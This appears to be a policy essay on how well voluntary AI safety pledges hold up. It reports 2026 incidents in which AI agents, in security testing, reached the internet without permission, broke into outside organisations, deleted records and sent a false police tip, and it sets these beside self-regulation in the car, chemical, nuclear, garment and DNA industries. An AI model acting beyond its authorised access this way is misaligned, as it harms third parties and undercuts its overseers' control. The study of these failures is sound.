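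In the September 2023 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards the policy required for them, regardless of what other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a pause, depending partly on where its competitors stood.

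Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The company argued more broadly that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. The new version of its safety framework also added regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them. The Future of Life Institute's experts rated this framework the most detailed they examined, but one of them judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

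Anthropic did not break its 2023 promise by withdrawing it. It would have broken the promise if it had kept the wording, trained a model that required safeguards it did not have, and carried on. A company that changes its policy first can make the same decision later without breaching it. Anthropic also announced the change and gave its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require.

However, the Seoul promise to stop makes no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic could reply that each company defines which risks are intolerable, and that a risk other developers are already creating is more tolerable than one it would create alone. That reading is possible, but it greatly weakens the promise. A commitment to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the commitment.

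Other companies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened earlier promises to pause, according to the institute's experts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took their findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had established a durable replacement. Kaplan identifies a real problem, but companies knew they had competitors when they made these promises.

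### Who found the accidents of 2026

None of the earlier pacts gave companies a deadline for telling the public about an accident. When models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026, the companies had to decide for themselves how much to disclose.

Hugging Face detected an attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that an alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the company's own agents, which they linked to the attack the next day. OpenAI first told the public on 21 July, in a statement that said its security team had discovered the activity internally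 but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had taken weeks to understand. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed instances of this before the end of the month. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later.

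Outsiders could check this case better than the others because the victim, Hugging Face, had its own records. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed account, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

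OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. It could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed an intruder. If OpenAI's models had not been caught, these incidents might never have come to light.

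Anthropic's July account was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, the company found a fourth break-in, from January. In a later assessment, it reported that in one of the original incidents the model had also deleted records, which the July account does not mention. The company also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude believed it was in a simulation. It now thought its models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence that the systems were real.

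Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the episode is a good reason not to rely on a company's first account, even an honest one. The company has since given METR eight weeks of wide access to transcripts and staff, with an option to extend, so METR can test the explanation. Ordinary readers cannot, because the victims are unnamed and most of the transcripts are private.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another organisation. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular, the outside firm that had also run the tests in Anthropic's cases. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on 27 July, and the timing suggests that Anthropic's review led to Meta's discovery, though neither company has confirmed it. Meta promised a full retrospective but did not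 name the victim, as a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) pointed out. Unnamed sources told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Outsiders had very little information at that stage to check these accounts.

Within three weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, three developers had disclosed break-ins, at least two of them only after outside prompting. AISI then reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). Transluce, an independent research lab, found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, and told the Canadian government about them on 28 September. According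 to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, but there are so many that it is hard to treat a company's silence as evidence of a clean record. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, or it may not have searched its test runs for them.

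### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Even a perfect score on the 2023 commitments would not prove that they changed what companies did, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without them. The companies that signed first may already have been doing much of what they promised. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to what the White House had asked for.

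The safety frameworks offer a slightly better test, because their dates are public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit in May 2024, so the pact cannot have caused those. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month they were due, so the deadline probably played a part. But European rules on general-purpose models were due to take effect that August, and these companies would soon have needed similar documents to comply. The Seoul deadline may have brought the frameworks forward by only a few months.

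Comparing companies that signed the Seoul commitments with those that did not does little to show whether signing made companies more likely to publish a safety framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and have no framework, but Mistral and Z.ai signed and also failed to publish one. The groups are very small, and the companies in them work under different laws.

Governments could have made it easier to tell what the commitments changed by asking each company, when it signed, which of the promised measures it already had in place. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they have changed because of it. The signatories of the 2026 accord have not promised such a report. If one of them later announces that it has an internal safety team, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it formed the team because of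 the accord or already had it.

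## What happened when other industries promised to regulate themselves?

It is hard to know what companies in any industry would have done without a promise. But some older voluntary schemes covered things that inspectors can measure, such as exhaust gases and toxic waste, and economists have had decades to study them.

When a voluntary scheme seems to have cut pollution, economists have to rule out two other explanations. Pollution may have been falling anyway because of new technology, a new law or a recession. The companies that joined may also have already differed from the rest, which is called a selection effect. If clean companies join because they have little to change, members will look good even if the scheme does nothing. The bias can also run the other way, because a scheme that attracts dirty companies in need of good publicity may help them improve and still leave members looking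 worse than non-members.

### Car makers and the 140-gram promise

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the agreements, puts the 1995 average at 186 grams, so the target meant a cut of about 25%. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers' associations promised to reach the same level by 2009. Members of the three associations sold about 90% of the EU's new cars.

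The promise was not legally binding, but it was far more precise than anything in the AI pacts. It set a numerical target and a deadline and, according to the European Commission (2010), specified the official test for measuring the result.

To keep the promise, the makers had to cut 46 grams in 13 years, or about 3.5 grams a year. By 2007 the average was 158 grams, according to *So big cars can be more fuel-efficient too!*, the campaign group Transport & Environment's summary of its own report. The makers had cut 28 grams in 12 years, or 2.3 grams a year, which left 18 grams for the final year. The 2008 average was about 154 grams, so the makers had delivered 32 of the 46 grams, roughly 70% of the promised cut.

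Even those 32 grams may not have resulted from the promise. In the same period, many European buyers switched to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre and whose fuel many countries taxed lightly. The Council of the European Union (2008) lists the promise as one of three parts of the EU's strategy, alongside better information for buyers and tax incentives for efficient cars. The promise's effect is also hard to isolate because almost every carmaker had made it, leaving few similar makers for comparison. Although the industry missed its target, the figures therefore don't show how much worse it would have done without one.

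The target also applied to the industry as a whole, so a maker of heavy cars could do little and hope that makers of small ones would bring the average down. If the industry missed the target, no single company had broken a promise. Transport & Environment complained that the industry would not publish each maker's figures. The group's own estimates show that BMW's average car used 7.3% less fuel in 2007 than the year before, while the whole market improved by 1.7%, which suggests that faster progress was possible.

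In 2005 an unnamed EU source told the trade publication Just Auto that it was "pretty common knowledge within the commission" that carmakers would miss their 2008 CO2 target, but "politically incorrect to say it". According to Just Auto's *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal*, emissions had fallen steeply in the late 1990s but barely at all since 2001. Although the average was public, the Commission did not acknowledge the failure until February 2007, nearly two years after the source's remark. It proposed a binding law that December (both dates are from WordDisk's *ACEA agreement*).

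The EU adopted the law in April 2009. It aimed for an average of 130 grams by 2015 and gave each maker its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. For every car it sold, a maker that missed its target had to pay €5 for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars in 2015 and missed by 5 grams would have owed €235 million.

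The average reached 140 grams in 2010, two years late, and fell below 130 in 2013. Between 2007 and 2010 it fell by about 6 grams a year, more than twice as fast as before. But a recession, high fuel prices and subsidies for scrapping old cars also pushed buyers towards smaller models in those years. Economists had no comparison group for the law either, because it applied to every maker. The makers met the legal target partly by getting better at the official test. By the mid-2010s, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars used about 40% more fuel on the road than in the test, up from less than 10% in 2001.

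### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. No government was a party to it, so it was not quite a voluntary pact in the sense used here. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made participation a condition of membership. Many chemical companies did not belong, so economists could compare members with non-members, which they could not do for cars.

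King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how loose the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The trade association that ran the programme had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

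The researchers followed 3,606 chemical plants until 1996, using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories have had to report releases of listed chemicals since 1987. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, so that large plants would not count as dirty just for being large. Companies that were dirtier than this norm were more likely to be members.

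King and Lenox found that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could report progress while falling behind its competitors.

A second test, which compared each company with itself over time to remove any lasting differences between members and non-members, gave a weaker result. Members still appeared to do worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

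*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed the selection effect more directly. It used a factor that made a company more likely to join but did not itself change pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants that were not members made it possible to estimate the effect of membership itself.

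Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to between three and four years of progress. The method assumes that what a company learns at a plant in one state does not make it cheaper to clean up its plants in another, which may not be quite true. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to a plant's size, found an increase of only 7% to 9%, and only in some of its analyses. Neither the draft nor the later paper found any sign that joining made the average member cleaner.

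King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because companies that belong to a respected scheme attract less suspicion from neighbours and campaigners, and can then relax their efforts to cut pollution.

The best evidence for the programme comes from accident data. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used a similar method and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. According to their slides, they counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching cannot correct for differences that the data do not record, such as how seriously managers take safety,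 so the true effect could be far from either estimate. Both estimates still suggest that membership reduced accidents, and even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

Companies in the programme seem to have become safer without polluting less. One plausible reason is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and shuts its plant, while routine pollution mostly harms people downwind. Managers would therefore have had much more reason to apply what they learned about explosions than what they learned about waste.

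### What outside certification added

The association tightened the programme in 2002, and from 2005 it required members to undergo audits by independent, accredited firms. Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Michael Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme.

Later studies have not found the improvement. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft, compares the change in emissions at member plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. If, for example, members' emissions fell from 100 tonnes to 80 while the others' fell from 60 to 48, both groups would have cut emissions by a fifth, and certification would appear to have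 added nothing. This method works even if members were dirtier throughout or a new law helped both groups, but it fails if something other than certification changed in 2005 for only one group.

In the final version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no statistically discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare.

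The result may be explained by what the auditors checked. They verified that a company had a management system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, but not whether its emissions had fallen. A company with careful procedures and modest goals could therefore pass, as one could under the 2026 accord.

Some of the evidence on certification is encouraging. Responsible Care modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and her colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants with that certificate cut pollution more than plants without it. They also report that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The law therefore already required much of what the auditors checked when the audits began, so certification could add less.

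### The 33/50 programme on toxic releases

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started 33/50, its first voluntary programme, in 1991. The agency asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies that joined got a certificate and some favourable publicity. There was no penalty for refusing to join, or for joining and doing nothing.

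By the agency's own count (EPA 1999), releases fell by half, from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, a year ahead of schedule. Nearly 1,300 companies joined. They were only 13% of those eligible but had produced more than 60% of the releases, because the agency had concentrated on the biggest polluters. Participants cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 40% at companies that stayed out.

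But the count starts in 1988, and the agency didn't send its first invitations until 1991. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 40% of the reductions achieved by 1992 came before the programme existed, and 26% came from companies that never joined. Some reductions were temporary because they resulted from lower production. GAO called others "paper" reductions because they came from changes in how companies estimated or reported their releases.

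The EPA's figures allow a rough version of the comparison that Vidovic and her colleagues made for certification. The yearly rates below are worked out from the totals:

| | Companies that joined | Companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in 1988 | 935 million pounds | 562 million pounds |
| Releases in 1990 | 743 million pounds | 522 million pounds |
| Releases in 1995 | 338 million pounds | 335 million pounds |
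| Average fall per year before the programme (1988–1990) | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Average fall per year during the programme (1990–1995) | 14.6% | 8.5% |

Companies that joined the programme were already cutting their releases three times as fast as the others before they were invited. Both groups sped up once it began, and those that stayed out sped up slightly more (by 4.9 percentage points a year, against 3.8). On this crude comparison, the programme achieved nothing. It could still have worked if it prompted companies that never formally joined to clean up, or if those that did had already made their easiest cuts by 1990.

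Another complication is that the Montreal Protocol required the United States to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. The EPA says that releases of the other 15 also fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995. The treaty therefore does not explain the whole decline, but the programme did not necessarily cause the rest.

Economists disagree about whether the programme caused the fall in pollution. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) concluded that the fall was a trend independent of the programme. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared factories within 197 companies that had joined, where some factories had made their own commitment to the programme and others had not. Comparing factories in the same company removes differences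 between companies, including differences in publicity. The committed factories were no better at cutting pollution than the others. However, the test would miss an effect if head office had told every factory to cut back, whether or not it had made a commitment.

Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed about 20,000 factories until 2013 and estimated that joining the programme cut toxicity-weighted releases by as much as 66% while it ran and by a further 20% to 30% after it ended. They argue that companies had invested in cleaner processes and kept using them. They also found cuts of up to 60% after 1995 in chemicals that the programme never covered, which they interpret as a lasting benefit that spread to other chemicals. But the selection effect would also produce this pattern if the companies that joined were cutting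 all their releases anyway.

Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988 releases, 186 missed their pledges. Together, those 186 had promised to cut their releases by about half but cut them by only 14%. All of that reduction came by 1990, before the programme began, and their releases then rose slightly. The total looked good because the other 593 companies cut far more than they had promised.

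### The wider record

The RSPB, Britain's largest nature conservation charity, published a review of more than 150 voluntary schemes from around the world, *Using Regulation as a Last Resort* (McCarthy and Morling, 2015). Over 80% performed poorly on at least one measure. Howe (2015) reports in *Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation* that most schemes set unambitious targets, many missed even those, and many attracted few participants.

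Counting a scheme as a failure if it did poorly on "at least one measure" is a strict standard. If 40% of schemes did poorly on each of three measures, and the failures were unrelated, 78% would do poorly on at least one. The 33/50 programme could count as a failure because only 13% of eligible companies joined, although those companies produced most of the pollution. Meeting a target also shows little about a scheme's effect, since an industry can meet an easy target by doing what it had already planned.

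The RSPB had a stake in the result because it campaigns for stronger environmental law, and the British government's policy at the time was to regulate only as a last resort. Three academics reviewed a draft, which offers some protection against bias, but the charity still chose the question and the measures. The review's conclusion is fairly moderate, and McCarthy, in *Voluntary schemes cannot replace environmental regulation*, grants that regulation doesn't "offer all the answers". The review also challenged the common belief that voluntary schemes are cheaper. According to TABLE, an academic platform on food policy, it found that they mostly shift monitoring costs from the public to companies.

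An academic review with no such campaign behind it reached a similar conclusion. The economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited a book of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, and summarised it in *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, published in Resources. The programmes' estimated effects ranged from zero to 28%, with the 33/50 programme achieving the most. Energy and climate programmes all achieved less than 10%, and typically about 5%.

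Meeting a voluntary target early can be a sign that the target was too easy. In 1995 German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20% by 2005, and by 2000 it had fulfilled most of its commitments. But the cement makers, the only sector with long enough records to check, had improved at about the same rate in the two decades before the promise.

Rewards and penalties affected results less than one might expect. Danish companies got back nearly all of an energy tax if they signed an efficiency agreement, and had to repay the money if they broke it. Estimates put the savings at 2% to 8%. Strong incentives mainly persuaded more companies to join, which still increased the total benefit. Morgenstern and Pizer think voluntary programmes make sense where a law lacks political support or would take years to pass, but "find it hard to argue" for them where the public wants major changes.

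Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies and also found disappointing results. Darnall told EPOnline's *Study* (2008) that companies outside a programme may set themselves harder goals than the programme does. The UK government's evidence review, *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation*, concludes that monitoring may improve results more than the threat of a law does.

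### How far this carries over to AI

All this evidence concerns pollution, fuel and factory accidents, and nobody has run a comparable study on AI. The chemical studies were possible only because a law Congress passed two years after Bhopal made factories report their chemical releases. King and Lenox warned that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI has no such register, so Wang and colleagues could score companies on the 2023 commitments only by what the companies had chosen to publish.

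A register of AI incidents would help, but it would be harder to interpret than a register of chemical releases. A factory can estimate its benzene emissions, but a developer has to search its records for break-ins, so the developer that searches most thoroughly would report the most incidents and might look the worst. King and Lenox had the same concern about Responsible Care, whose members may have seemed dirtier partly because they reported more carefully.

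The worst harms may also be too rare for statistics to show whether a pact reduces them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had thousands of plants to study, and by their higher estimate, about 4 in every 100 would have had a serious accident each year without Responsible Care. Only six companies signed the 2026 accord. Suppose each would otherwise have a 2% chance a year of its model helping someone cause a catastrophe, and the accord cuts that to 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would rise from 55% to 74%. That would be an enormous benefit, but five years without a catastrophe would be more likely than not even without the accord, so they would be poor evidence that it had worked.

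The contrast between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry may be the most useful guide. It suggests that AI developers will work harder to prevent failures that hurt them directly, such as theft of their model weights, than harms that fall mainly on strangers and are hard to trace. For example, investigators might never trace a biological attack to the developer whose model had helped with it.

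Partial success is also worth less in AI. The European car makers missed their target, but the cuts they did make kept carbon dioxide out of the air, whatever their competitors did. Someone who wants to misuse AI and is blocked by five developers' safeguards can turn to a sixth developer's model.

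## How have voluntary promises been enforced in other industries?

By 2000 the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had never expelled a member for falling short, and companies that missed their 33/50 pledges faced no penalty. Other industries have backed voluntary safety promises with real consequences. American nuclear operators inspect one another and send the results to their insurer. Clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh gave trade unions the right to take them to arbitration. Companies that make DNA to order agreed to check what they sell, and the US government tried to use research grants to get other suppliers to do the same.

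The nuclear and Bangladeshi schemes are famous partly because they seem to have succeeded, so they are a better guide to how enforcement works than to how often it succeeds.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American nuclear companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund through dues. The industry already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

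Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. Full reviews by teams of roughly 18 to 25 experts alternate with smaller visits. Some inspectors work for INPO and others are on loan from other companies' plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The inspectors watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, and they examine maintenance, fire protection, training and management. INPO's standards often go beyond federal rules. At the end, the team scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and explains the result to the company's chief executive.

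A poor score can raise an operator's insurance premiums, because INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own. Operators can't avoid a higher premium by going without cover, because federal rules require them to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up their own sites after an accident.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes a more personal penalty. At INPO's annual meeting, chief executives learned how one another's plants had scored, so the head of a poorly run company had to sit among peers who knew it. INPO's current account mentions "peer-to-peer accountability" but not this practice, and it treats the details of each plant's results as private.

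If a company still does not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It seems never to have done so, since every licensed operator has belonged to INPO continuously.

The NRC has much stronger powers. It can fine an operator or order a reactor to shut down, and INPO's work can prompt it to act. The NRC accepts INPO's system for accrediting training programmes as a way to meet federal training rules, which lets it do fewer inspections. If the accrediting board withdraws its approval, the operator must tell the NRC why, and the NRC inspects immediately if the reason is a significant safety problem. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules that the operator has not reported, it also undertakes to make sure the NRC hears about it.

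INPO could not fix Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania, without the NRC. *Peach Bottom Chronology*, by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that an INPO evaluation in December 1984 found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as "longstanding". In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The problems continued, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

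By then INPO had known about the decline for more than two years. It did not make its strongest intervention until early 1988, after the regulator had closed the plant, when INPO's president, Zack Pate, took his criticism of senior management to the company's directors. INPO probably helped to push out the company's chairman and president, who left soon afterward. The plant restarted in 1989.

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979. INPO reports that the median plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its potential output, that industrial accidents are near their lowest rate ever, and that far fewer plants get poor scores. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Plants also lose money whenever they shut down unexpectedly,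 which gave managers another reason to run them well.

Figures on work-hour waivers, elsewhere in the NRC report, suggest that peer inspection has limits. Plants restricted working hours to prevent fatigue, but managers could waive the rules. In 1999, after two decades of INPO inspections, about a quarter of the 40 sites that supplied figures each granted more than 2,000 waivers while reactors were down for refuelling and repairs. One site granted 7,553. The NRC adopted enforceable limits in 2008, and in all of 2010 the average site granted 38 waivers. The two counts may not cover exactly the same waivers, but the drop is so large that the new limits must explain much of it.

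### Clothing brands accept arbitration in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The following month, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (the Bangladesh Accord) with trade unions. Joining was voluntary, but each brand that signed entered a five-year contract that the unions could enforce. More than 200 companies eventually signed. They bought from about 1,600 factories, and the scheme covered 2.5 million workers, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. IndustriALL and UNI were the two global union federations that signed.

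The scheme's engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers. The scheme published their reports, and each factory got a list of repairs with deadlines. If the owner refused to make the repairs, every brand in the scheme had to stop buying from that factory. This was a serious threat to a business that might sell most of its output to a few foreign customers.

The brands also had to require their suppliers to meet the deadlines, and they had to negotiate prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable. If the unions thought a brand was failing to do this, they could complain to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

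The unions used this power in 2016 against two brands that they accused of breaking both duties. On 4 September 2017 the three arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims, according to *Arbitrations commenced by workers unions under the 2013 Bangladesh Accord*, by the law firm Freshfields. The first brand settled that December. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, according to *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018), a note by the law firm LALIVE. The arbitrators closed both cases on 17 July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

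In IndustriALL's announcement of the second settlement, Christy Hoffman, UNI's deputy general secretary, said it would help more than 150 factories make repairs "that were needed years ago". The two settlements together covered well over 200 factories. The unions also reported $300,000 for a fund to support supply-chain workers. Even if the whole $2.3 million had gone to repairs at 150 factories, each would have received only about $15,000, which doesn't pay for much structural work. The settlements mattered more as proof that a brand could have to pay money over a commitment it had made voluntarily.

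The process was also slow and partly secret. The arbitrators kept the brands' names confidential, so shoppers never learned which companies the unions had accused. Both cases settled before a ruling on their merits, so other brands did not find out exactly how much help they had to give their suppliers. The unions relied on lawyers who worked for free, and a poorer complainant without such help might never have brought a case.

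When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the dangers the engineers found in their first inspections, by the scheme's own count. Many factories had missed their original deadlines.

Comparing the Bangladesh Accord with a rival scheme can help show how much the Accord's arbitration clause added. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies refused to sign the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. The Alliance was smaller, covering roughly 600 to 700 factories at a time. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published results and told its members to stop buying from owners who would not make repairs. But unions were not parties to the Alliance. Members had a duty to one another to pay their fees, but no union or worker could take a member to arbitration for failing to help a supplier.

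When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. By these figures, the Alliance did at least as well as its stricter rival, even though it had no union arbitration. The comparison is rough, because each scheme counted its own repairs and the Alliance's figure is from several months later. The schemes also shared several hundred factories, so repairs that one demanded could improve the other's results. Critics also compared the Alliance with its rival from the start.

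The features the two schemes shared probably account for most of the factory repairs. Factory owners in both faced outside engineers, public reports and the loss of important customers. Arbitration put pressure on the brands, and a count of repairs doesn't show whether a brand paid its fair share of the cost.

### DNA suppliers check their orders

AI might one day give a novice the expertise to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but the novice would still need DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies are therefore one of the few barriers to biological misuse that could still hold if an AI developer's safeguards failed.

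The companies screen orders by checking whether the requested sequence matches the genetic material of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a shared screening protocol. The US government issued guidance as a voluntary "best practice" in 2010, and the industry updated its standards in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), an article in a Frontiers journal.

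The consortium has no inspection teams like INPO's. It can ask a careless member to leave, but it has no power over a supplier that never joined. Screening also costs money, and a company that refuses a suspicious order may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't screen.

In April 2024 the Biden administration tried to change these incentives through research grants. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, required scientists with federal funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened. A supplier could still choose not to screen, but it would lose those customers. The method resembles the one in Bangladesh, where buyers also made a promise that required sellers to change.

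The checks on nucleic acid suppliers were light. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explains that suppliers declared that they followed the framework, and customers were supposed to confirm that a supplier had made this declaration. A scientist could place an order after finding the company on a list of suppliers that had made the declaration, but the list didn't show whether the company's screening worked.

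Customers were due to start checking on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening. They had not done so by July 2026, according to Legis1, a policy news site that cites the Congressional Research Service. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), still describes the new version as pending.

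Specialists disagree about whether the requirement survives in the meantime. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats Trump's order as already requiring companies that supply federally funded scientists to screen. The Frontiers article concludes that the order canceled the requirement and left the future of screening uncertain. The second reading seems closer to the truth, because Trump told agencies to make sure that scientists buy from suppliers that follow the *updated* framework, and nobody has published one.

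Trump's order was meant to be tougher than Biden's policy. It called for violators to lose federal research grants for up to five years and to face liability under the False Claims Act. But the penalties for screening violations were to be part of the new framework, so they have been delayed too.

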